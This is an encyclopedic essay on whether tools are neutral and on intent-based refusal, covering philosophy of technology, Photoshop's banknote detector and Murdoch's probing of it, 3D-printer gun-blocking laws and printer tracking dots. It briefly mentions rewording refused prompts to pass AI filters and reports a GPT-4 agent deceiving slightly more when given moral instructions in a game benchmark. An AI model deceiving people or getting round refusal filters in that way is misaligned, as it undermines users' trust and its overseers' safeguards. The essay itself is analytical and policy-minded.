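# Neutral tools and intent-based refusal: from image editors to language-driven AI

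## What it means for a tool to be neutral

Intent-based refusal is the practice of building an AI tool to decline requests that suggest a harmful purpose. It has only recently become possible. For decades, image editors, word processors and drawing programs carried out whatever operations their users chose, with no information about why. People who instruct a tool in ordinary language often reveal what they want the result for, and the tool's maker can train it to respond to that information. Whether this means that software used to be neutral and no longer is depends on what "neutral" means.

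A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes text as input and produces text as output. An image generator produces a picture from a written description. A prompt is the instruction a user types or speaks to either of them. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "allowed" and "not allowed". Refusal here means that an AI tool declines all or part of a request because of policy rather than inability, and refusal training is the part of a model's training that rewards it for refusing. A model has open weights when its maker publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model without the maker's supervision.

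### Value-free, purpose-blind, even-handed

Philosophers who call a tool neutral usually mean that it carries no moral or political values and that only its uses do. This is known as the value-neutrality thesis. On this view, a knife is neither good nor bad, and only what people do with it, such as committing murder or peeling an orange, deserves blame or praise.

A tool can also be neutral in the sense of being blind to purpose. A purpose-blind tool receives only operations or data and has no representation of what the user wants them for. And people call a tool neutral when it is even-handed, serving opposing parties or viewpoints alike, which is what is at stake when critics ask whether a chatbot treats left and right the same. Stanford CIS (2006), the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, carried a defence of neutral technology that leans on even-handedness. A programmer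 can build an online system for settling disputes that puts every European at a disadvantage, and that system is biased. But the programmer could have favoured Europeans just as easily with the same technology, so the technology underneath is neutral, or, as the post itself adds, "impartial" would be more accurate. (Lawyers have a further use of "neutral tools", for deciding when a maker answers for what its users do.)

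These meanings are easily confused. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky, that "the hammer doesn't care whether you use it to build a house" or to crush a skull. Heyndels presents it as an example of the value-neutrality thesis being taken for granted. Read literally, though, the remark describes purpose-blindness. A hammer cannot distinguish between these uses, and that would be true even if hammers embodied values.

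The historical claim about creative software concerns purpose-blindness, and a purpose-blind tool can still favour some people and uses over others. Miller recounts in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that early colour film had many pigments for capturing light skin but rendered darker skin flat, and that the standard card for calibrating colours in photo development showed a white woman. The film was purpose-blind, because it reacted to light and held no information about why anyone took the picture, but it served light-skinned sitters much better than darker-skinned ones.

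The philosopher David Morrow explains this kind of tilt by how much time, money or effort a tool saves. John Danaher, who set out Morrow's argument in a 2017 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, retells the example of a woman who lives three hours from New York and likes musicals. She goes to her local theatre until a fast train cuts the round trip to Broadway from nine hours to five. The train changes what she will probably do, without any information about her reasons. Morrow's more harmful cases work the same way. Industrial fishing gear, for example, makes overfishing easy for people who mean no harm, and the fish stock still collapses. Danaher is not fully persuaded that the fishermen escape blame, since some of them know what they are contributing to. But the premise that people tend to do more of what a tool makes easier is hard to deny, and it applies directly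 to image editors, which made it easy to repair photographs seamlessly and also to forge them.

Luciano Floridi goes further in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2023). He calls every technology "double-charged" because people design it for some uses rather than others, so it pulls towards both good and evil, usually with unequal force. He considers digital technology more like a Swiss Army knife than a bayonet. His view is compatible with the claim that a Swiss Army knife cannot detect what its owner is about to cut.

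### The value-neutrality thesis and its critics

The fullest defence of the thesis is Joseph Pitt's 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Miller reconstructs its argument roughly as follows.

1. If artefacts carry values in any non-trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts carry no values, or carry them only in a trivial sense.

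Pitt's test case is a set of road bridges on Long Island. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and therefore the Black passengers who depended on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and both sides in the philosophical debate treat it as an illustration. Pitt imagines a drawing of an overpass that gives numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, with nothing to mark one as racism and the other as engineering. He finds no values in the finished bridge either, since he can see its bricks and pavement but no value with a colour or weight. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action, and he argues that a bridge cannot endorse anything. The "trivial sense" in his conclusion is that engineers weigh cost against safety,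 so their products reflect values only as any human decision does.

Miller disputes both premises and the charge of triviality. Against the first premise, Miller argues that values in technology often work because nobody notices them. A city bench with high bars between the seats keeps homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by just see a bench. Against the second, Miller argues that investigators can find values by asking what reason a feature could have. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function effectively and those features have no other reasonable justification. In reply to the charge of triviality, Miller argues that artefacts differ from ordinary decisions because they last. Moses's overpasses went on blocking buses long after the attitudes that produced them had lost their official standing.

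The "no other reasonable justification" condition is hard to meet. A bench maker, for example, can say that the bars help older people stand up. Image editors are very unlikely to meet it, because the tools that copy and blend pixels have many innocent justifications, so Miller's principle gives no ground for calling them tools of deceit.

Heyndels agrees with Miller that the thesis is false but thinks Miller's reasons for rejecting it are wrong. A value may be identifiable even if some people fail to notice it. A non-programmer cannot tell from Twitter's code whether the site boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. So Miller has not refuted Pitt's first premise. Against the second premise, Miller cited design documents that state values openly and danger signs whose shape and reflective surface serve safety. Heyndels replies on Pitt's behalf that the sign's meaning exists for the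 people who read it, while the metal itself is value-neutral.

Heyndels objects to the second premise because it treats an artefact as a merely physical object. Masses and shapes alone can't explain what makes a hammer bad or a car faulty. That requires the idea of a function, which in artefacts goes back to what people intend. Researchers can study functions by ordinary methods. Historians use documents to argue about what Moses wanted from the bridges, and sociologists work out what a totem pole does for a group whose members never thought about it. Where the intended function is plainly good or bad and most actual use matches it, the value is as identifiable as the function, as with sea dikes that protect people from floods or bench spikes that keep the homeless away. Where use departs from the inventor's intention, our judgement of the artefact can change too. Most accounts say that Alfred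 Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that ever since.

This seems the stronger of the two replies, but a defender of neutrality such as Pitt could accept everything the historian discovers and insist that it concerns Moses's values rather than the bridge's. Heyndels partly concedes this, writing that the values in artefacts derive from human action or culpable neglect. Most philosophers of technology nonetheless disagree with Pitt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, largely because artefacts have functions and affordances (possibilities for action that they offer) that suit them to some goals and not to others. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also finds the neutrality thesis inadequate.

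The case against the neutrality thesis implies less about software than one might expect. Heyndels reads the thesis as the claim that no artefact *could* embody a moral value. One good counterexample refutes that claim, but critics can still accept that many particular tools are neutral. The counterexample also has no bearing on purpose-blindness, a tool's inability to detect what its user intends. The bars on the bench were built for a purpose, but they stop a tired commuter from taking a five-minute nap just as they stop a man with nowhere else to sleep.

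Danaher says the value-neutrality thesis would clearly fail if a technology had its own agency, developing preferences and acting on them. In 2017 Danaher judged that "we are almost there, but not quite". Philosophers still disagree about whether AI systems can be agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christian List's 2025 argument that some AI systems may count as intentional agents if that is the best way to interpret their behaviour, and Sven Nyholm's opposing view that agency stays with the humans who direct the machine.

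Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, use Pitt's own definition of values to argue against the neutrality thesis. Pitt says bridges have no values because they decide nothing. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that an artificial agent does decide, since it picks an option by ranking the alternatives, which is what values are for. They require a machine to represent a value as well as act in line with it, so a cash machine that pays out the right sum does not embody honesty. Their evidence comes from a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which researchers had labelled the players' actions for deception, killing, theft and other transgressions. An agent running on the language model GPT-4, with a paragraph of moral instructions in its prompt, committed fewer transgressions in every category except deception, where it did slightly worse. A prompt can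 therefore change what a system chooses, though Pitt could still answer that the values belonged to whoever wrote the instructions.

We don't need to settle the question of agency to discuss refusal. A tool is no longer blind to purpose once it contains a classifier that sorts requests by their likely purpose, even though nobody would consider that classifier an agent.

### What an image editor receives

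A conventional image editor treats a picture as a grid of numbers and edits it by changing their values. *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection* (2016), a paper on finding doctored images in the life sciences, describes an image mathematically as "nothing but a matrix of pixels with different values". O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. History and Actions*, from a handbook on Adobe's image editor Photoshop, describes editing as a series of adjustments to the original pixels, each building on the last. The program stores this series, and a user can save a sequence of steps as an "action" and run it again. Photoshop can also keep a log, for which Adobe's CS3 manual lists three levels of detail. The lowest records when the user opened and closed each file, and the higher ones add the text of the editing steps, but none records why the user made the edits.

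A woman scans a torn family photograph, and the tear shows up as a pale, jagged line across her grandfather's jacket. She uses the clone tool, which copies pixels from one spot to another, to cover the line with dark cloth from beside it. She then hides the seam with the healing brush, which blends copied texture into the surrounding colour, and raises the contrast a little.

Now suppose a tenant is suing a landlord over a crack in the bedroom wall. The landlord's photograph of the wall also has a jagged line across it. The landlord samples the plaster next to the line, paints over the crack, heals the seam, raises the contrast and saves the file for the court. In both cases the image editor receives a sampling point, a brush size, a brush path and a few numbers for the contrast.

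Suppose somebody writes a rule that takes this sequence of commands and returns either "allow" or "block". Both users send the same sequence, so the rule must give both the same answer. If it allows the sequence, the falsified evidence goes through, and if it blocks the sequence, the grandfather's jacket stays torn. Making the rule cleverer does not help as long as the commands are all it sees. (In practice the coordinates would differ, but no coordinate is more honest than another.)

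A rule that also took the picture's content into account would distinguish the jacket from the wall, but it would fail in the next case. Suppose the tear in the family photograph ran through a handwritten date, and the photograph matters to an inheritance dispute. The owner restores the date as best she can. The file is identical whether she frames it or gives it to the court as an undamaged original, so only what she does with it afterwards makes it false evidence.

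Scientific publishing has long faced this problem. *Filling in the Gaps* (2007), published in *PLoS Biology*, calls it unethical to darken a band on a gel (a laboratory image in which the bands are the data) or to remove a few stars from an astronomical photograph for a technical paper, but it allows illustrators far more licence in pictures for teaching. The editing software has no information about which use a picture is for. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* (2021) divides mishandled images into accidental cases, where researchers did not know the rules, and intentional ones, where they set out to support a conjecture. That distinction depends on the researcher's intent, which detection software does not identify either. *SILA* (2022), which presents a system for analysing scientific images, notes that most edits to them are legitimate, and its system looks for modifications regardless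 of their purpose. Such software can show that somebody altered an image, but a person has to find out why.

### From operations to descriptions

Photoshop now has both a purpose-blind interface and a language-driven one. In March 2026 Adobe added an AI assistant to the web and mobile versions as a public beta (PetaPixel, *Photographers Can Now Tell Photoshop How to Edit Their Images*, 2026). On the phone, the user types into a field headed "Describe what you want to do", and the traditional tools are in a separate tab (Adobe, *Edit images with AI Assistant*, 2026). A test version for the desktop program followed in June and carries out edits of several steps across a whole composition (Hook, *Photoshop Desktop AI Assistant (Early Beta)*, 2026). Users who would rather do the work themselves can ask for a set of steps instead (Adobe Research, *Do it for me, or show me how*, 2026). Adobe's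 *Use AI Assisted Editor* (2026) describes a simplified mode driven by prompts, from which the user can switch back to the ordinary editor at any time. A user whose request the assistant declines can therefore often use the clone tool instead.

The claim that language has ended the neutral tool, in the sense of the purpose-blind tool, has three steps:

1. Older tools could not judge purpose, because they received only operations and data.
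2. A language interface reveals purpose, because users put what they want into words.
3. Restriction by purpose therefore becomes possible.

The retouching example is good evidence for the first step, but it shows only that such tools could not restrict use by purpose. They might still have been able to restrict it in some other way.

The second step is too strong. The picture at the head of PetaPixel's report shows a spoken instruction to make the background more vibrant, which describes an edit but gives no reason for it. "Remove the crack" hardly reveals more about the user's purpose than the brush strokes it replaces. It is a dual-use request, meaning that it can serve legitimate or harmful ends and does not show which the user has in mind. A user may add "so that the judge won't see it", or say something equivalent earlier in the conversation. Even then the tool has only the apparent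 intent, the purpose that the request and its context suggest, and this may differ from the real one. Users may lie about their purpose, and a novelist may ask about poisons only to write a scene. Language lets users state a purpose, but the tool still has to infer the real one.

The third step is only that a restriction is possible. The restriction may still be inaccurate, and even an accurate one may be unjustified. It also requires a maker who controls the tool while it runs. The maker of an open-weight model will never see a user's prompt, even if it states the user's intent openly, and cannot keep the user from removing the safeguards.

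### Content, identity and intent

An intent-based restriction depends on a judgement about what the user means to do. Under one, an assistant would repair a family photograph but decline to doctor a photograph for a landlord, provided the conversation revealed the landlord's purpose. An identity-based restriction depends on who is asking, and works through licences, age checks or closed accounts. A content-based restriction depends on what the material is, whatever the user means to do with it.

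Real policies combine restrictions on content, uses and people. In its guidelines for generative AI features, Adobe (2026) forbids users to create explicit nudity. This rule restricts content, so it applies to an anatomy teacher as much as to anyone else. Adobe also forbids any use that breaks the law or harms others, a rule nobody can apply without some idea of the use. Finally, it reserves the right to disable the accounts of users who break the rules, which restricts the person.

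Users can't easily tell the kinds of refusal apart. Adobe's *Known Issues in Photoshop Elements 2026* explains that the message "We can't process this prompt" may mean a conflict with the guidelines, and advises the user to reword the prompt and try again. The reworded prompt may have the same purpose as the original. If it succeeds, the filter was probably reacting to the wording or the content it named, rather than to the user's purpose.

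Checking content doesn't require inferring anyone's purpose, so a tool that can't detect purpose can still do it. Image editors included code that recognised banknotes long before they accepted prompts.

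## Blocking by content: banknotes in image editors and gun files in 3D printers

In January 2004 Adobe admitted that its new image editor, Photoshop CS, contained code to stop people copying money. A customer had complained on the company's support forum that the program behaved strangely when it opened a picture of a US $20 bill. The cause was the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), banknote-recognition code that central banks supplied to makers of image software and hardware. CDS is a content-based restriction inside a purpose-blind tool, and it checks only whether a picture looks like a banknote. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could put a similar check into 3D printers to stop them from making guns, although gun parts are much harder to recognise than banknotes.

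### A request from the central banks

The governors of the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, authorised work on the system in May 2000 because personal computers and digital imaging tools had become a growing counterfeiting threat. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a working group of 27 central banks and note-printing authorities, developed it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) did not announce it publicly until March 2004, in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*. BIS said that several leading manufacturers had adopted the system voluntarily, that it could not track anyone's use of a computer, and that consumers would notice no difference in the products. Some consumers had already been complaining about the difference for two months.

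*Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, an Associated Press report from that January carried by CRN, cites Kevin Connor, Adobe's director of product management, who said the company had kept quiet about the code because the bankers asked it to, and that the average customer would never encounter it. Rival software from the Taiwanese company Ulead also blocked banknotes. The president of a Photoshop users' group in San Diego objected that Adobe was putting the powers of government into a commercial package, and other customers feared that the company would go on to block copyrighted or adult images. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, thought Adobe should have told its customers about the code prominently and wondered how closely the central banks had let Adobe examine it. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, praised the technology.

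Connor had drafted a public reply on 7 January and sent it to the Bank of Canada for approval. Eugenie Foster of the US Federal Reserve forwarded it to colleagues the next morning, adding that the situation was "unfolding much as we anticipated" and that the draft needed only minor edits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later published the emails (Foster, *Cat's out of the bag*, 2004). In the draft, Connor conceded the system's main limitation, which was that CDS would stop people from scanning their own banknotes "even if your usage intent is entirely within legal boundaries". Connor proposed sending those people to their central bank, which could supply lawful images that Photoshop would open. For example, a designer who wanted a $20 bill for a marketing brochure could ask the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing.

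Connor also argued that the system benefited Adobe's customers. Counterfeit money is a "hot potato" because nobody reimburses a person who unknowingly accepts a forged note, and that person could be any customer. This is a fair point about who bears the loss, but it supports the detector only if the detector reduces the number of forged notes, and Connor offered no evidence that it does.

In August 2004, the European Central Bank (ECB) was pressing to go beyond voluntary adoption, with EU rules that would bind manufacturers and importers of both hardware and software, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. The Associated Press had already reported a formal proposal in the European Union to require all software companies to include the technology. In *Veiligheidsnormen voor beeldbewerking bij scans van bankbiljetten*, Gerhard Schmid (2004), a member of the European Parliament,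 called the mechanism an important contribution against forgery and asked the European Commission whether it intended to make it compulsory. Adobe's current explanation, *Photoshop and CDS*, mentions no such duty and gives the central banks' request as the company's reason for including the code.

According to figures the ECB published at the same time, banks and police took about 307,000 forged euro notes out of circulation in the first half of 2004, down from 311,000 in the first half of 2003. It would be a mistake to credit CDS with this fall of just over one per cent. Photoshop CS was still new, so many people with a scanner must have been using older software, and the ECB described the level of counterfeiting as a plateau.

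### Testing a secret detector

The central banks did not disclose how CDS worked, and even the companies that shipped it could not see the source code. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studied it from the outside by automatically generating test images, feeding them to the software and recording which ones it refused (*Software Detection of Currency*, 2004).

Colour photocopiers already had a simpler way of recognising money. Many banknotes carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of five circles, usually yellow and about a millimetre across. According to a diagram in the slides Murdoch presented that May, the circles show up clearly in the blue part of a colour scan, so a copier can easily find them and refuse the page. One photocopier that researchers had tested refused pages with the pattern and copied pages without it.

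Murdoch found that Photoshop did not look for the same circles, although people had at first assumed that it did. It opened one piece of a £10 note that contained every known instance of the pattern, but refused a nearly identical piece even after Murdoch had blanked out the circles. The pattern was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to trigger a refusal. Photoshop and its competitor Paint Shop Pro also refused part of a $20 note that did not contain the pattern. The two programs gave the same result even on borderline images, which suggested that they used the same detection code, and a string of characters in that code pointed to Digimarc, a digital watermarking company. News reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written the code for the central banks.

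The detector could recognise a banknote from a small fragment. Murdoch cut smaller and smaller squares from a scan of a £20 note, starting from points spread across it. The smallest square that the software still blocked was 319 pixels on each side, about 1.5 per cent of the scan's area.

Response times gave another clue. The programs opened ordinary pictures quickly and refused ordinary banknote scans after a short delay, but they took a few seconds longer on borderline images. Murdoch inferred that the code ran a series of tests, with the slower and presumably more accurate ones at the end. Each test would add to a score for how much the image resembled money. The program would refuse the image if the score rose above an upper limit, open it if the score fell below a lower limit, and otherwise run the next test. This is a guess about hidden code, but it fits the delays well.

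A detector like this can block a picture that shows no banknote (a false positive) or let a banknote through (a false negative). Murdoch never managed to produce a false positive, but false negatives were reportedly easy to find, and he concluded that the designers had tuned the detector to risk missing banknotes rather than blocking other pictures. Adobe had a commercial reason to want this. It said it had rejected earlier versions from the central banks because they blocked too many innocent pictures.

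Murdoch's false positives are mistakes about content, but a detector can also be right about the content and still stop somebody who is doing nothing wrong. In December 2025 a photographer took a picture of a receipt with some cash in the frame, and Photoshop 2026 would not open it. Ripps (2025) asks on Adobe's forum, in *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, how anyone can edit a picture that includes US money. According to the error message, the application did not support printing images of notes, but he had only tried to open one. The detector made no mistake by Murdoch's measure, since the photograph did show money.

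Ripps quoted the American rules, which allow colour illustrations of US currency if they are one-sided and either smaller than three-quarters or larger than one and a half times the real size, and if the maker destroys the files after their final use. Most of these conditions depend on what happens after the file opens, so Photoshop cannot check at that point how large the print will be or whether the photographer will delete the file later. An Adobe community manager answered with a link to the company's page about CDS. Ripps replied that this did not really answer his question, and another user pointed out that Adobe had added the feature at the banks' request and that it had always worked this way.

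Some customers feared in 2004 that Adobe would block adult material next. They were partly right, since Adobe now forbids explicit nudity in its generative AI features. But that rule comes from Adobe's own guidelines, and Adobe still describes CDS as a system for banknotes only.

### What New York's law requires

A typical 3D printer pushes melted plastic through a moving nozzle and builds an object layer by layer. It follows a long list of simple movements, which a program called a slicer generates from a digital model. In April 2026 EFF gave the example of a plain rectangular part with a few holes and recesses. Its file was 173,490 lines long, and no line identified the object. The printer therefore has even less information about what it is making than an image editor, which has the finished picture. A check for guns has to work out the shape from the movements or examine the model before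 slicing.

New York's legislature made this check a condition of sale in its annual budget, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "blocking technology" as technology that can keep a printer from starting any job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or illegal firearm parts. Such a printer would therefore refuse jobs by default, whereas Photoshop opens a picture unless it detects a banknote.

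The law also covers any machine that makes an object from a digital design by cutting material away, such as a computer-controlled mill. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers (the part of a gun that holds the firing mechanism), the major components of a firearm, and any part "designed and intended" for converting a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The last category depends partly on intent. The algorithm receives only a file, so it can compare the part's shape with the shapes of known conversion parts but can't determine what anyone intended.

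To support the comparison, New York may build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. It must guard the library against misuse, since a complete collection of printable gun designs would help the people the law is meant to stop.

The legislature left open whether the blocking technology would work. Within ninety days of the law taking effect, state agencies must convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, AI, digital security and firearms regulation. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards. If it finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, no rules are required until it decides otherwise. If it finds that blocking is feasible, the state has nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year after that. These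 periods add up to three years, so Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, puts the start of the mandate at 2029 or later.

The ban in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) applies to sellers. A member of the gun industry who breaks it owes $5,000 for each product, and the attorney general can go to court to stop any seller from breaking it. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences may buy an unrestricted machine if the attorney general first confirms their licences in writing.

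In July 2026 EFF welcomed some late changes to the law. The legislature had dropped a requirement to sell every printer face to face, and had reduced the penalty for storing and sharing gun files from a felony to a misdemeanour. EFF still objected that the law did not require the working group to deliberate in public or to protect consumers. It said lawmakers had in effect "passed a vibe" and left others to decide what it meant. The central banks also kept their work secret, but they had finished their detector before they asked companies to install it.

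### California's condition and Washington's failed bill

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The legislature had already weakened the bill considerably by removing two provisions, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. One would have banned the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology from March 2029, a date that amendments first moved to December 2029. The other would have made it a crime to disable the technology with intent to manufacture firearms.

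The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to write its own requirements, and the ban begins one year after it publishes them. If the department finds such a standard in July 2027 and takes the full two years, the ban could begin in mid-2030. If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking, in which case the ban does not take effect.

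Washington's House Bill 2321 would have moved faster, with a starting date of July 2027, but BillTrack50's *Requiring three-dimensional printers be equipped with certain blocking technologies* (2026) lists it as having died in committee on 12 March 2026. Stevenson's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* reports that a companion bill, HB 2320, did advance. According to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*, HB 2321 explicitly stated that an algorithm "does not need to produce a perfect success rate" as long as it met the technical standards for detection.

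### The case for blocking at the machine

Supporters want to stop untraceable guns before anyone makes them. A printed gun has no serial number, and its maker needs no background check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, says in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that it stops these weapons "at the source, before they can harm our communities." Lieb reports that police and other agencies sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report does not separate printed guns from those assembled from kits or made by other means. EFF replies that people nearly always commit gun violence with commercial firearms.

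Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns, according to the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, but children and people with felony convictions can break those laws at home with little risk of discovery. A printer that blocks gun files makes the laws harder to break. At its most ambitious, a mandate for such printers aims to create what the legal scholar Michael Rich calls an impossibility structure, which makes a class of crime effectively impossible to commit.

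Most of the argument for these laws requires only that they make printing a gun harder. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, notes that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easy option, and that supporters are betting that friction will discourage most would-be gun makers. Someone who downloads a file on a whim may give up when the printer refuses it, even if an expert would not. Moms Demand Action, Everytown's grassroots network, adds that the California law covers only future sales and is designed to limit disruption to legitimate printing. The friction argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many people would give up, which nobody has yet had the chance to measure.

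People also disagree about whether the detection can work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which makes software for searching 3D shapes, told Lieb that geometric search is "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem". Physna presumably stands to gain from such a mandate. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the legislation but says "it's not going to work", because criminals will change their designs or print elsewhere. He calls the legislation more of a political statement than anything else.

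### The objection from general-purpose machines

Schneier praised the banknote detector in 2004 but opposed New York's proposal in February 2026. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026), he says he understands the goals but that "the solution just won't work". He compares the proposal to digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to stop people copying films, music and books, because both try to prevent general-purpose computers from doing specific things. He refers readers to the writer Cory Doctorow for the fuller argument.

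Cory Doctorow gave a talk in 2011 called *The Coming War on General Computation*. According to the summary in Williamson (2012), *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, he argued that the fight over copyright was only "a skirmish", and that other industries and governments would try to control computers in the same way. Doctorow soon applied the point to 3D printing. A column reposted on his site Craphound listed kits for making semi-automatic guns fully automatic among the objects that would bring in new groups of "would-be network/device cops".

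1. A general-purpose computer can run every valid program.
2. Nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the harmful ones.
3. So anyone who wants to forbid a particular use has to add software that watches what the owner does and stops it.
4. Owners will remove that software if they can, so it has to be hidden from them or locked against them.
5. A machine that hides things from its owner or overrules its owner is dangerous to everyone who uses it, including people who never wanted the forbidden use.

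The first premise is a standard result in computer science. Doctorow illustrates the second in *The internet was made for privacy*, a January 2026 post on his blog Pluralistic, by comparing computers to knives, since nobody can make a knife that cuts only for good purposes. A 3D printer is a mechanical device with a small computer inside, not a full computer, but the comparison holds well enough because the printer will trace any path within its reach.

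The weak point is the step from the third premise to the fourth. Software has to be locked against its owner only if the aim is to stop everyone, including people who will work to bypass it. CDS is a counterexample, since Adobe has shipped it for more than twenty years without taking control of anybody's computer, even though Murdoch thought a skilled person could probably bypass it without much trouble and a determined counterfeiter could use another program. An imperfect check may be enough if the purpose is to deter casual offenders, which is also the approach in Washington's bill.

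The argument is stronger against print blocking, because every object the owner makes would have to pass the check. EFF expects that many printers will lack the computing power to reconstruct a shape from their own movements. Manufacturers would then have to either send every file to an online service, which exposes private designs, or make the printer accept only files signed by an approved slicer. The second option would tie owners to the manufacturer's software, and perhaps eventually to its plastic. If the company went out of business, its printers might become useless. New York's working group has to recommend safeguards against circumvention, which pushes manufacturers towards this kind of lock. California dropped its proposal to make disabling the blocker a crime, which removed one of the harshest consequences EFF had warned of.

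EFF also fears that the system will spread to other material. The first part of its series on print blocking compares the mandate to making HP stop people from printing harmful messages or recipes on paper. EFF also warned Californians of a threat to free expression and consumer choice. A company might use the same scanning to block a spare part that it says infringes its trademark. Barros Farrar notes that there are no current plans to extend New York's system beyond firearms. Still, this worry is better founded than the similar one about Photoshop in 2004. Software that compares a file with a library of shapes can check for any shape its operators add, so extending it would take a new law or a company's decision but little new technology.

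Some makers instead compare printers to older tools. A commentary in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* points out that nobody requires lathes to "phone home before turning metal", and that the law punishes people who make illegal things rather than people who own tools. Governments have usually taken this approach, but supporters of New York's law can answer that a lathe takes skill to use while a printer needs only a file. New York's definition follows this reasoning fairly closely, since it excludes hand-operated lathes but includes machines that cut metal from a digital design.

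### Banknotes and gun parts compared

Schneier's two opinions are compatible because banknotes are easier to detect than printable guns. Central banks issue a limited number of designs and control all of them. They can print marks such as the EURion circles on a note to help machines recognise it, and they know what a new note will look like before any forger does. The people who design printable guns have no reason to help a detector, and a new design reaches New York's library only after somebody has found it online or police have seized the gun.

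A forged banknote is also harder to disguise from a detector than a gun part, because it has to look real to be accepted. A forger who changes the design enough to fool the detector risks spoiling the forgery. A gun part only has to fit and work, so its appearance can vary a great deal, and a detector broad enough to catch the variations will also flag objects that aren't gun parts.

Ordinary objects can resemble guns or gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes might look like gun parts and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble an auto sear, a small part that makes a semi-automatic weapon fire continuously. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a model hand drill, which has a grip and a barrel like a pistol. Film props and toy guns are even harder to distinguish from real weapons because they are designed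 to look like them.

Because very few print jobs are guns, even an accurate detector would mostly block harmless jobs. Suppose that a hundred of every million print jobs are gun parts, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand. It would then block 90 gun parts and about 1,000 other objects, so roughly eleven out of every twelve refusals would be mistakes. These figures are invented, since no approved detector exists to measure. The detector's designers could reduce the mistakes by requiring a closer match, as Adobe did when it sent back the early versions of CDS, but then more gun parts would get through. Murdoch's tests suggest that the banknote detector could require a closer match and still recognise an ordinary scan of a note, but nobody has shown that a gun detector can do the same.

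Both systems compare shapes, and neither detects intent. CDS treats Ripps's photograph of a receipt and a forger's scan alike, and a print blocker that recognised a pistol frame would block a licensed gunsmith and a fourteen-year-old alike. Lawmakers and central banks have had to deal with purpose outside the software, by having a person or an office decide beforehand who may do what. Central banks supply images to people who want to reproduce money lawfully. California exempts printers that their owners use exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, and New York's attorney general checks a gunsmith's licences before the sale.

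## Tracing instead of blocking: printer tracking dots

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page they print. The dots encode data that identifies the machine, so an investigator with a forged ticket can find out which printer produced it. They don't prevent printing, and the printer needs no information about what a page is for, because that question comes up only after someone has used the page and aroused suspicion. A banknote detector has to allow or block a file when it is opened.

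### Reading the code

A team led by EFF broke the first of these codes, for Xerox's DocuColor printers, in 2005. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the printer repeats a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows over the whole page. Each grid measures about half an inch by an inch, so even a scrap of paper can carry a complete copy. The dots are hard to see in white light but look black under a blue lamp.

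The top row and the leftmost column are used to check for reading errors. In the other columns, a dot in the second row counts for 64, a dot in the third for 32, and so on down to 1 at the bottom, and the column's value is the sum of these numbers. The printer adds a dot in the top row wherever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, and it uses the leftmost column in the same way for the rows. If someone misreads a single data dot, one row and one column will appear to have an even number of dots, and the mistake is where they cross.

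The guide uses the serial number 00654321 as an example. The printer splits it into the pairs 00, 65, 43 and 21 and gives each pair a column. The column for 65 has dots in the rows for 64 and 1, plus a third in the top row to make the number of dots odd.

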